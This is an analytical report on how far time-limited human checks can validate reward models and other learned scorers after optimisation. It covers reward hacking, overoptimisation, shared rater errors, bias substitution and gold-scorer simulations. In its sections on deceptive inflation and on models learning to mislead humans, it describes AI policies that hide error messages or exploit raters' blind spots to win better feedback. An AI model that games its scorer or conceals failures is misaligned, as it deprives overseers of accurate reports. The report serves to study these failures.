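# Whether Time-Limited Human Judgement Can Validate Learned Scorers After Optimisation Pressure

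## The question and the terms it needs

A learned scorer is a model that gives a number to another model's output. Developers build scorers because many qualities they want from an AI system, such as faithfulness in a summary or helpfulness in an answer, are easy for a person to recognise but hard to write down as a program. The quality a scorer should track is called its intended property. Developers then train or select a second model, the policy, to produce outputs with high scores.

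No scorer tracks its intended property perfectly, and a policy optimised to score well may produce outputs that score well for the wrong reasons, which is known as reward hacking. So after optimisation, developers often have people look at some of the outputs, for seconds or minutes each, to see whether high scores still go with high quality. This check takes little time, and people are good at noticing some kinds of failure. The question is when developers can rely on it to judge the scorer.

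A scorer is usually called a "reward model" when it is used in training and a "metric" or "automated grader" when it is used to monitor a finished system. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two do much the same job and that the researchers who study them seldom read each other's work. This report uses "scorer" for both.

### How developers make a scorer

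The older method starts from human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train a model that summarises posts from the website Reddit. Raters read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The researchers then took a language model, gave it an extra output layer that produces a single number r, and trained it until the difference between two summaries' numbers predicted the raters' choices:

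P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of 1 point means the rater should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had earlier fitted the same kind of formula to choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players. It also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

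The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues did this by setting the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0. The scorer is trained to predict the rater's choice, so it learns about quality only as far as the choices reveal it.

The newer method starts from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model acts as judge and marks the output on each criterion, and the score is usually a weighted sum of the marks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives it as r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where x is the prompt, y the output, cₖ a criterion, s the mark on that criterion and wₖ its weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest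 five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One criterion is that the answer has exactly five artefacts, which a judge can count. Another is that the language stimulates curiosity, which leaves about as much to judgement as a comparison would.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training with off-the-shelf language models, rather than specialised ones, as judges. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat the whole pattern of passes and fails as evidence about one underlying quality instead of simply adding up the marks. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI judgement is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. Averaging over many judgements reduces noise but not bias.

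### How a policy is optimised against a scorer

Best-of-n selection is the simpler way. The policy produces n outputs for one prompt, the scorer rates them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional work, used this method with n = 4 and a language model as judge. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer, often rely on related techniques.

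Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy produces an output, the scorer rates it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the choices behind high-scoring outputs more probable and those behind low-scoring outputs less probable. Stiennon and colleagues ran this cycle for a million summaries. When the scorer is learned from human judgements, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

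With either method, searching harder for high scores means more optimisation pressure. Researchers often measure this pressure by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They estimate it by sampling outputs from the optimised policy, dividing each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. A value of 0 means that the two policies behave identically. With natural logarithms, a value of 3 means that a typical output is about 20 times as probable under the optimised policy as under the starting policy.

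For best-of-n the value follows from n alone, as long as ties are rare. Let u be the share of the policy's outputs that a given output beats on score. Keeping the best of n multiplies that output's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of this factor comes to

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 for best-of-4 and about 5.9 for best-of-1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses it but warns against comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning by KL divergence. Changes unrelated to the score still increase the divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding very little to it.

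In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for divergence from the score. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into one narrow kind of output. It also keeps the outputs near those that the scorer met in its own training, and this second purpose bears directly on validation, because a scorer fitted to one range of summaries carries no assurance about summaries outside it. Push far enough, and a policy can reach overoptimisation, the stage at which further gains in score come with a fall in the intended property.

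### Three quantities that can come apart

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that are easily confused in talk of "human feedback": what developers truly want, such as a correct program; what an individual rater reports within a time limit; and the score that the policy trains on. The best evidence of whether an output is what developers want is careful judgement, meaning untimed or expert evaluation or a ground-truth test. Where quality is subjective, even careful judgement has to start from somebody's standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves.

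An invented example shows how the quantities diverge. A policy summarises long leases for tenants, and the intended property is that the summary gives the correct fee for leaving early. In one lease, clause 12 requires one month's notice, and clause 31, much further in, sets the fee at two months' rent. Raters have one minute per summary. The scorer, trained on earlier one-minute ratings, now gives higher scores to long, well-organised text.

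| Summary | Fee correct? | Rater, one minute | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain sentence: two months' rent, see clause 31 | Yes | Approves, having looked up the clause | Low |
| Long, with headings, the same paragraph three times over, no fee | No | Rejects at once | High |
| Well organised: one month's rent, see clause 12 | No | Approves, having seen "one month" in clause 12 | High |
| Well organised: two months' rent, no clause given | Yes | Rejects, having found only clause 12 | High |

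Comparing the scorer with the rater reveals the scorer's mistakes on the plain sentence and the repetitive summary. It gives a false alarm on the correct summary that cites no clause, because there the rater is wrong. The summary that cites clause 12 is the harmful case. Rater and scorer make the same mistake about it, which is called a shared error, so comparing them reveals nothing. The shared error in this example is hardly a coincidence, because the scorer learned from one-minute ratings, which contain little information about what a minute's reading misses. Wen and colleagues make the general point that a scorer built from human ratings inherits the raters' weaknesses.

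### What "validate" can mean

Developers who report that people have validated a scorer may be making very different claims. The weakest claim is that the optimised outputs show no gross failure. Raters look for repeated paragraphs, a switch of language, or text that ignores the prompt. This takes little time and no expertise, and if a failure is common, raters will find it in a handful of outputs.

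A stronger claim is that one policy is better than another, for instance that the policy is better after optimisation than before. Raters can make many mistakes and still get this right. Suppose they approve 90% of correct lease summaries and 30% of wrong ones. A policy that is correct 60% of the time then gets 66% approval (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), and one that is correct half the time gets 60%. The better policy gets more approval here, but only because the raters' error rates are the same for both policies, and optimisation may change those rates.

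Measuring the true level of quality requires still more information. The 66% approval in the example cannot be converted into the policy's accuracy without knowing how often raters approve correct summaries and how often they approve wrong ones. The false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, matters most here, and finding it requires careful judgement of at least a sample of the same outputs. Comparison-based checks avoid this problem because they only rank outputs. A finding that raters prefer a policy's summaries to human-written ones most of the time does not show how good either set is.

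The most demanding claim is that the scorer has no exploit for the policy to find. This claim covers every output the policy might produce, including answers to prompts no rater has seen. A sample in which raters find no exploits can at best suggest that the kinds they would recognise are rare.

Developers also test scorers before any optimisation, by measuring how well the scorers predict human choices on comparisons held back from training. This test is useful, but it covers outputs similar to those in the training data, and Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer had seen only a fairly narrow range of summaries. Optimisation moves the policy out of that range, so scorers also have to be tested afterwards.

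### How long raters get, and why

The time per judgement varies between studies by a factor of about a thousand. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips of one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Wen and colleagues gave raters up to three minutes for a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and up to ten minutes for a program, which raters could run on their own test cases. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare pieces of work that take an expert seven hours on average to produce, and each comparison took over an hour.

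These figures are not all limits in the same sense. The contractors with the video clips chose their own pace. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour but kept only raters who met minimum standards of speed and agreement with the researchers, so raters were under time pressure even without an on-screen clock. Some studies set a minimum time instead. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) excluded ratings completed in under ten seconds from its analysis, as too quick for anyone to have reviewed both answers.

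Cost is the most obvious reason to limit the time people spend on each judgement. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement by a frontier AI model costs under one cent. The training run in *Autorubric* (2026) had 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight outputs per prompt, for a total of 12,800 outputs. The automated judge cost about $12 for the whole run. At a dollar or more per output, human judgements would have cost at least $12,800.

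Scoring every training output by hand would also take too long. If a person had spent one minute on each of the million summaries in the training run of Stiennon and colleagues, the work would have taken nearly 17,000 hours, and the policy would have had to wait for every score before it could improve. Human data also arrives slowly. Lambert describes a typical contract as delivering weekly batches over six weeks. People therefore provide a limited set of judgements, and a scorer provides the rest. Human time is also limited when the scorer is checked later. Gao and colleagues note that accurate preference estimates need many labels, particularly when the differences are small, so with a fixed amount of human time, spending longer on each output means judging fewer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues faced a similar choice and usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover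 more comparisons.

### Drift in the policy, the scorer and the raters

Agreement between scorer and raters can fall over time, so a good result from a quick check in March may not hold in June. The remedy depends on what has changed.

Training is meant to change the policy's outputs. A fixed scorer can therefore become less reliable, because it now has to rate outputs unlike those it was trained on. KL divergence from the starting policy roughly measures how far the policy has moved.

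The scorer may also change during training. Christiano and colleagues kept refitting their scorer to new human comparisons while the policy trained, and chose a training algorithm that could cope with a changing reward. Yazdani and colleagues update their scorer during training using the judge's verdicts on the policy's latest outputs. Updating helps a scorer keep up with the policy, but any check made before an update was of a different scorer. Shan and Shao warn of "criterion drift" in systems that revise the rubric and the policy together, where each can pull the other away from the original aim.

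Raters' standards can shift as people gain practice or as new people join. Stiennon and colleagues call this "labeler drift". To detect it, they included comparisons between summaries from a fixed early model and the human-written references in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each. A change in that proportion suggests that the raters' standards have shifted, because neither set of summaries has changed. Lambert lists as an open question whether repetitive labelling itself changes what people prefer.

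The same method separates the other two cases. If a developer stores old outputs and runs the current scorer on them, any change in the scores comes from the scorer. If both the scores and the human ratings of the old outputs hold steady while agreement on new outputs falls, the policy now produces outputs on which the scorer, the raters or both are less reliable. Finding out which is less reliable requires judging the new outputs carefully.

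## Theory: what a quick check can and cannot detect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, gives the general reason to doubt a scorer after optimisation: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It does not specify how much worse the measure becomes, or whether a person looking at the outputs would notice. To answer either question, we need a model of the scorer's errors.

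The simplest model treats the score as true quality plus noise. Suppose every output has a true quality X, and the scorer gives it X + Z, where Z is a random error unrelated to quality. Outputs with very high scores are then partly good and partly lucky, so on average they are worse than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues discuss this as the regressional form of Goodhart's law, a term from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. They give the expected true quality of an output with score s as

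E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. If X and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is one half, and an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The formula is exact when X and Z are independent and normally distributed. It is a close approximation when X is normal and Z stays within a narrow band around its mean.

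Because the fraction is always positive, the formula implies that quality falls short of the score but never declines as the score rises. In the example, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, whether the score is 2 or 10. A developer who knew that this was the only problem could keep optimising and discount the scores. But in the simulations of Gao and colleagues, quality eventually fell as the score rose. They concluded that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

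### Errors that the rater shares

The formula has no human in it. To add one, split the scorer's error into a part that a hurried rater also makes, S, and a part that only the scorer makes, Z:

score = X + S + Z

quick rating = X + S

In the lease example, the shared error S includes the mistake about clause 12, which looks right to both the scorer and the rater. The scorer-only error Z includes the high score for a paragraph that appears three times. Let X (true quality), S and Z be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively. The score, X + S + Z, then has variance 2. Each part's expected contribution to a given score is proportional to its variance, so a score of 2 consists on average of 1 point of true quality, 0.5 of shared error and 0.5 of scorer-only error.

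Raters who look at outputs with a score of 2 will therefore give them 1.5 on average. The developer sees a gap of 0.5 between score and rating, when the gap between score and true quality is 1. The check has revealed half the problem, and nothing in the ratings points to the other half. In general the share it reveals is

Var(Z) / (Var(S) + Var(Z))

Adding more raters does not help, because the average of their ratings only gets closer to 1.5. Good agreement between scores and ratings before optimisation also gives little reassurance. In this example, over the policy's ordinary outputs, scores have a correlation of 0.87 with ratings but only 0.71 with true quality.

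Optimisation pressure makes the hidden error larger in absolute terms. The average winning score is about 2 in best-of-8 selection and about 4.6 in best-of-1,000 selection, where the average true quality is 2.3 and the average rating is 3.4. The check still reveals half the gap between score and quality, but the ratings now overstate quality by 1.1 points instead of 0.5. Because quality and ratings both rise, a developer can still tell correctly that the policy improved, but the ratings overstate the improvement by about 50%.

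The table shows what happens at a score of 2 when the total error variance stays at 1 and the shared part changes.

| Variance of S | Variance of Z | Expected true quality | Expected rating | Share of gap revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | None |

The table can be read as a single scorer checked by raters with different amounts of time, with the most patient at the top. This reading assumes that more time shrinks S. Because the scorer has finished its training, a mistake that raters stop making stays in the score and moves from S to Z. The ratings then fall towards the outputs' true quality, though the outputs themselves are no better. The assumption is plausible for a clause that the rater had no time to find, but much less plausible for an error that only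 an expert would recognise. A persuasive text might even mislead a patient reader more than a hasty one, so whether extra time helps in practice is an empirical question.

Shared error can also grow when the scorer learns from more hurried ratings, which makes the scorer less accurate and the check less able to detect the problem. Suppose the variance of S rises to 2 while that of Z stays at 0.5. An output with a score of 2 then has an expected quality of 0.57 and an expected rating of 1.71. The gap between score and expected quality is larger than before, and the check reveals only a fifth of it.

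A developer who knew the variances could easily correct the ratings. In the original example, the expected true quality is two thirds of the rating, whatever the score. But the developer cannot estimate that fraction from scores and quick ratings alone, because both contain true quality and shared error only as a sum. Separating the two requires careful judgement of some of the outputs.

### Rare but very large errors

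When errors are normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that high scores always partly reflect quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than both being moderately large.

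Their model of selection keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. Suppose error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently light tail, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the surviving outputs grows without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a lighter tail, the expected quality of the survivors returns to the average of the unselected outputs. All the selection has gone into finding errors. (The proof needs slightly more than a heavy tail, a condition known as subexponentiality, and a finite average quality.)

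How much a quick check reveals now depends on which error has the heavy tail. If it is Z, outputs with extreme scores have average quality and get average ratings, so the check reveals almost the whole gap between score and quality. If it is S, those outputs still have average quality, but their ratings rise with their scores, so the check misses most of the gap. A check may therefore do far better or far worse than the half-and-half result of the Gaussian example, and its performance under light optimisation is weak evidence of which.

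A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose quality has variance 1 and the scorer's ordinary error has variance 0.5. Suppose also that one output in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score without changing its quality. The table gives averages over many prompts.

| Selection | True quality | Rating if raters recognise the trick | Rating if the trick fools them |
|---|---|---|---|
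| Best of 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Best of 100 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7.4 |

The trick rarely appears among ten candidates, but among a thousand it appears for 63% of prompts and is then nearly always selected. As the number of candidates grows, quality rises and then falls, which the regressional formula cannot produce. Raters who recognise the trick report the fall accurately, while those it fools report a large improvement. A check at best-of-10 could not have told the two groups apart, because their ratings differ there by only a tenth of a point. The trick matters because it makes some errors far larger than a normal distribution would allow, although its fixed size means that the errors are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. No real scorer meets that strict definition, because a model that accepts inputs of limited length can give only finitely many scores.

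Heavy tails also make a small KL divergence less reassuring. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. The construction raises the probability of scores above some large t to c/t. This adds about c to the average, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. With t = 1,000 and c = 1, one output in a thousand carries the exploit, so a rater who reads fifty outputs will probably see only ordinary work. The proof shows that such a policy exists, not that training would find it, and Kwa and colleagues think actual training would more likely increase both score and divergence.

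To see how likely this is with real scorers, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger scorer's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller scorer's scores did too, but the larger scorer's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced, 1% of the time, the highest-scoring string they found would have raised its average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Such a small gain at such a high divergence suggests that these scorers had no enormous errors that the search could find and a policy could exploit at low KL divergence.

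This is mildly reassuring about catastrophe but gives no evidence about shared error, because a light-tailed score can still consist largely of S and the measurements involved no human raters. The light-tailed guarantee also requires error and quality to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. For instance, if polish takes effort away from accuracy, the outputs with the most flattering errors will tend to be the worse ones.

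### When a repair moves the bias elsewhere

Developers usually try to fix the faults they find. If raters notice that the optimised outputs are too long, the developer will change the scorer so that length no longer raises the score. The convenient way to test the change is to run the old and new scorers on an audit set, a fixed collection of outputs, and see whether the score still rises with length.

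Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no test of this kind can be sufficient. A scorer usually has several biases, and the features behind them are correlated. Once length no longer raises the score, the policy may shift towards another feature that still does, such as a confident tone. They call this reward bias substitution. Their theorem covers every statistic computable from the audit set, even when the true quality of every output in it is known.

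The proof is easier to follow with names for its three abstract features: length, confidence and true quality. The original scorer adds up all three, and the repaired scorer adds up only confidence and quality. In the audit set the features are uncorrelated. Four developers now use these same two scorers and this same audit set, but each starts from a different policy. The four starting policies differ only in how length goes together with the other features in their outputs. Under a KL penalty of strength β, switching from the original to the repaired scorer changes the optimised policy's averages by

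change in confidence = −corr(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −corr(length, quality) / β

where the correlations are those in the starting policy's outputs.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | −0.5 | None | Rises | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Shifts | Rises | Improvement, with another bias disturbed |
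| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Shifts | Falls | Bias substitution |
| Uncorrelated | 0.5 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

Every number computed from the audit set is the same for all four developers, so none of them can use these numbers to determine which outcome they have. Knowing the true quality of the audited outputs does not help, because the outcome depends on how length and quality are related in a different set of outputs.

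The theorem is broader than its name suggests because it counts any shift in another irrelevant feature as substitution, even a fall. With the correlations used in the proof, confidence falls. The argument also holds in the more alarming case, where confidence rises, if the sign of the correlation between length and confidence is reversed.

The result requires that the policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, that scores and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The most important condition is that the audit outputs do not come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, a developer can reweight them to estimate what the optimised policy will produce, although Lamparth and colleagues warn that this becomes unreliable when optimisation favours outputs that the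 starting policy hardly ever produces. The theorem also proves only that such cases exist, not how common they are. Tests on fixed sets do provide some information. In a study by Xueru Wen and others, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, the accuracy of ten scorers on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

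Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a different test is enough. The developer optimises one policy against the original scorer and another against the repaired one, then compares the two policies' averages for true quality and for every other suspect feature. The proof is short because the table defines its outcomes by those differences. The result is useful in practice because it shows developers what to measure. But passing the test rules out substitution only among the features on the developer's list, and comparing averages misses changes that leave the average unchanged.

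A human check after optimisation looks at the right outputs, so the impossibility result does not rule it out. But the check also needs to measure true quality, which a quick check does not do. If the policy shifts from writing longer answers to using a confident tone, and hurried raters are also swayed by that tone, the ratings may rise while quality falls. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to estimate true quality with a judge that does not share the specification of the optimised reward.

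In the Gaussian example, repeated rounds of quick checking and repair remove Z but leave S, because raters can report only the errors they notice. If the repairs remove Z completely, the scorer improves, and two thirds of each point of score reflects true quality instead of half. But scores and ratings then agree perfectly, so the check cannot detect the remaining gap between score and true quality. A developer who watched agreement improve from round to round could not tell this scorer from a perfect one.

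Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in actual training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, by reinforcement learning against an open scorer, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of response. They ran each setting four times. Average response length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the heaviest. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 61%. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer rather than choose it, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right.

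The penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage, since the runs without a penalty stayed close to the untrained model on all these measures. The size of the damage is less certain. With four runs, the 95% interval for accuracy at the heaviest penalty is 29% to 52%, and the changes at the middle setting were at or near the edge of significance. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from extra wrong answers rather than bolder claims. The experiment is good evidence that a repair can succeed on its target and do harm elsewhere. It is plausible that the pressure shifted specifically to confidence, though sycophancy, which the experimenters also tracked, showed no clear change.

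A rater with a minute per answer would have noticed that the answers were shorter and sounded slightly surer, but would have had to look up the facts to notice the rest. The same scorer has other biases, some obvious on a quick read and some not. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit by Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy, which found that the scorer gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between words and to text with an invented quotation from a named official. Anyone would notice the spaces, but the quotation looks like good sourcing unless the rater tries to find it.

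Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing scorer biases and found none that reported enough evidence to establish a successful repair. Thirteen neither showed a fall in true quality nor measured true quality on an optimised policy. They also retested a published method for removing length bias, using five scorers. Across a whole set of prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, where best-of-n selection operates, four of the five scorers now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of those four the new bias was stronger than the old one.

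### Unread text as an unseen event

So far, S has arisen by accident and selection has favoured it. A policy in training can also produce S systematically by changing what the rater sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this for evaluators who observe only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The evaluator forms a belief from the log about what probably happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief.

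Feedback of this kind teaches the policy to maximise apparent value, meaning the value that evaluators infer from what they see. For any single piece of work, apparent value may exceed true value (overestimation) or fall short of it (underestimation). Averaged over everything a policy does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If no policy is both truly best and best-looking, the policy that looks best has higher apparent value and lower true value than the truly best policy. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the policy that looks best, so the right side must be larger too. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues derive two failures from this.

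**Deceptive inflation** occurs when a policy raises both its apparent value and the average overestimation, relative to a reference policy. In the software example, the assistant can suppress error messages. An evaluator who finds no message about a package cannot tell whether the assistant skipped installing it or hid a failed installation. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough, an attempt with hidden errors gets the best feedback. The term does not imply that the policy intends to deceive, only that false beliefs arise systematically because they lead to better feedback.

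**Overjustification** occurs when a policy lowers the average underestimation and also lowers true value, because it puts effort into making its work visible. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, and the evaluator tends to suspect that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then gets a higher rating by printing a long, detailed log, even though the evaluator would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who fills a weekly one-hour meeting by recounting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

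A quick check can miss both failures, but for different reasons. Under deceptive inflation the ratings are too high, and a check by people with the same limited view will repeat the error because it measures the same quantity that the policy learned to maximise. Under overjustification the ratings may be accurate, and nothing in the sample looks wrong because the better outputs that the policy has stopped producing aren't there to compare. For example, a summariser that has learned to fill lease summaries with quoted clauses, because raters like to see proof, may state every fee correctly but leave out the tenant's duty to repaint.

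Lang and colleagues assume in their proof that what happened fully determines what evaluators observe, that comparison data is unlimited, and that evaluators do not know which policy they are judging. They also assume that evaluators choose at random, with probabilities given by a formula like the one scorers use, applied to the values the evaluators infer. Their theory concerns events that evaluators cannot see, such as a hidden error message. A rater with one minute to judge a long document is in a somewhat different position, because everything is on the page.

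The extension holds for text the rater never reads. What the rater has read takes the place of the log, and the rest of the output and its source document takes the place of the unseen events. The rater can choose where to look, and headings can steer that choice, as long as the same text always leads the rater to read the same parts. If raters skim at random, the equation above still holds on average, but what is learned from the feedback no longer exactly matches the apparent value in that equation, so the theorem applies only approximately. The theory also allows for mistaken beliefs, since it does not restrict what evaluators infer from what they see.

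The theory fits less well when the rater has read the decisive sentence but not understood it. One could call this a false belief too, but that wouldn't explain what effect more reading would have, whereas the remedy for unread text is to read it. The theory also doesn't cover fatigue or differences between raters, because it assumes one evaluator with fixed values.

Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the evaluator's limited view statistically, by building the evaluator's beliefs into the learning procedure. They tested this in four small simulated cases where the ordinary procedure went wrong. The corrected procedure found the best policy in three, one by what they consider luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so evaluators' choices contain no information about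 how they would value the difference. By the same reasoning, two summaries that agree in everything a rater has time to read will get the same rating on average, whatever the rest contains, and no analysis of the ratings can separate them. Somebody has to read the rest for at least some of the outputs. Lang and colleagues point to work on combining a few full observations, which are hard to obtain, with many partial ones, which are easier.

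## Simulations in which a stronger model stands in for the human

To trace how quality changes with optimisation pressure, researchers must measure it many times, at several levels of pressure and for several scorers. This soon becomes too expensive with human raters, because the differences between neighbouring points are small. If raters prefer one policy's outputs to another's 52% of the time, it takes about 4,900 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split, under the usual conventions of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Those comparisons cover only one step along one curve. Stiennon and colleagues did trace a curve with human raters in 2020, but much of the later work instead uses a gold scorer, a stronger model whose scores the researchers treat as the truth.

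Usually, the gold scorer labels the comparisons that train the scorer under study. Researchers then optimise the policy against the trained scorer, and the gold scorer grades the results. Both scorers can rate every output, so researchers can track the gap between the two ratings cheaply at every stage.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Later simulations follow the design Gao and colleagues used in 2022. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" scorer from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, stood in for the human. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained scorers of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised a policy against each one.

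As pressure grew, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the trained scorer's own score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early gains and β the losses that eventually overtake them. Both have to be fitted to data, and they differ between the two methods. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

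best-of-n: d* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

reinforcement learning: d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·d*

Under best-of-n, the whole gain is gone at twice the distance where it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at that method's own peak.

An example with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, shows what the best-of-n curve means for someone checking outputs. The formula given earlier converts n to KL divergence.

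| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at about best-of-147, and the curve around it is very flat. A developer who checks at best-of-16 and best-of-1,000 will find that the outputs have improved slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95, and will have no reason to suspect that the peak lies between the two checks. Even perfect raters would report the same improvement.

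Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. β fell smoothly as scorers got larger. More training data also helped, although scorers of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the two peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence had an effect similar to stopping early. It raised the trained scorer's score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, though this result may depend on the training settings.

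The regressional formula cannot produce this fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to outputs outside the range on which the scorer was trained. Retraining the scorer on fresh gold labels during optimisation might therefore help. If this is done in k equal stages, and α and β stay the same at each stage, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k. They did not test this prediction.

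### How much optimisation a data set can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

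σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Two limits apply to how much a policy can gain, and the lower one determines the maximum. Under the KL budget, a policy within K of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The data set the second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and contain no information about any other answer. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM answers. The highest of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so this limits the gain to about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

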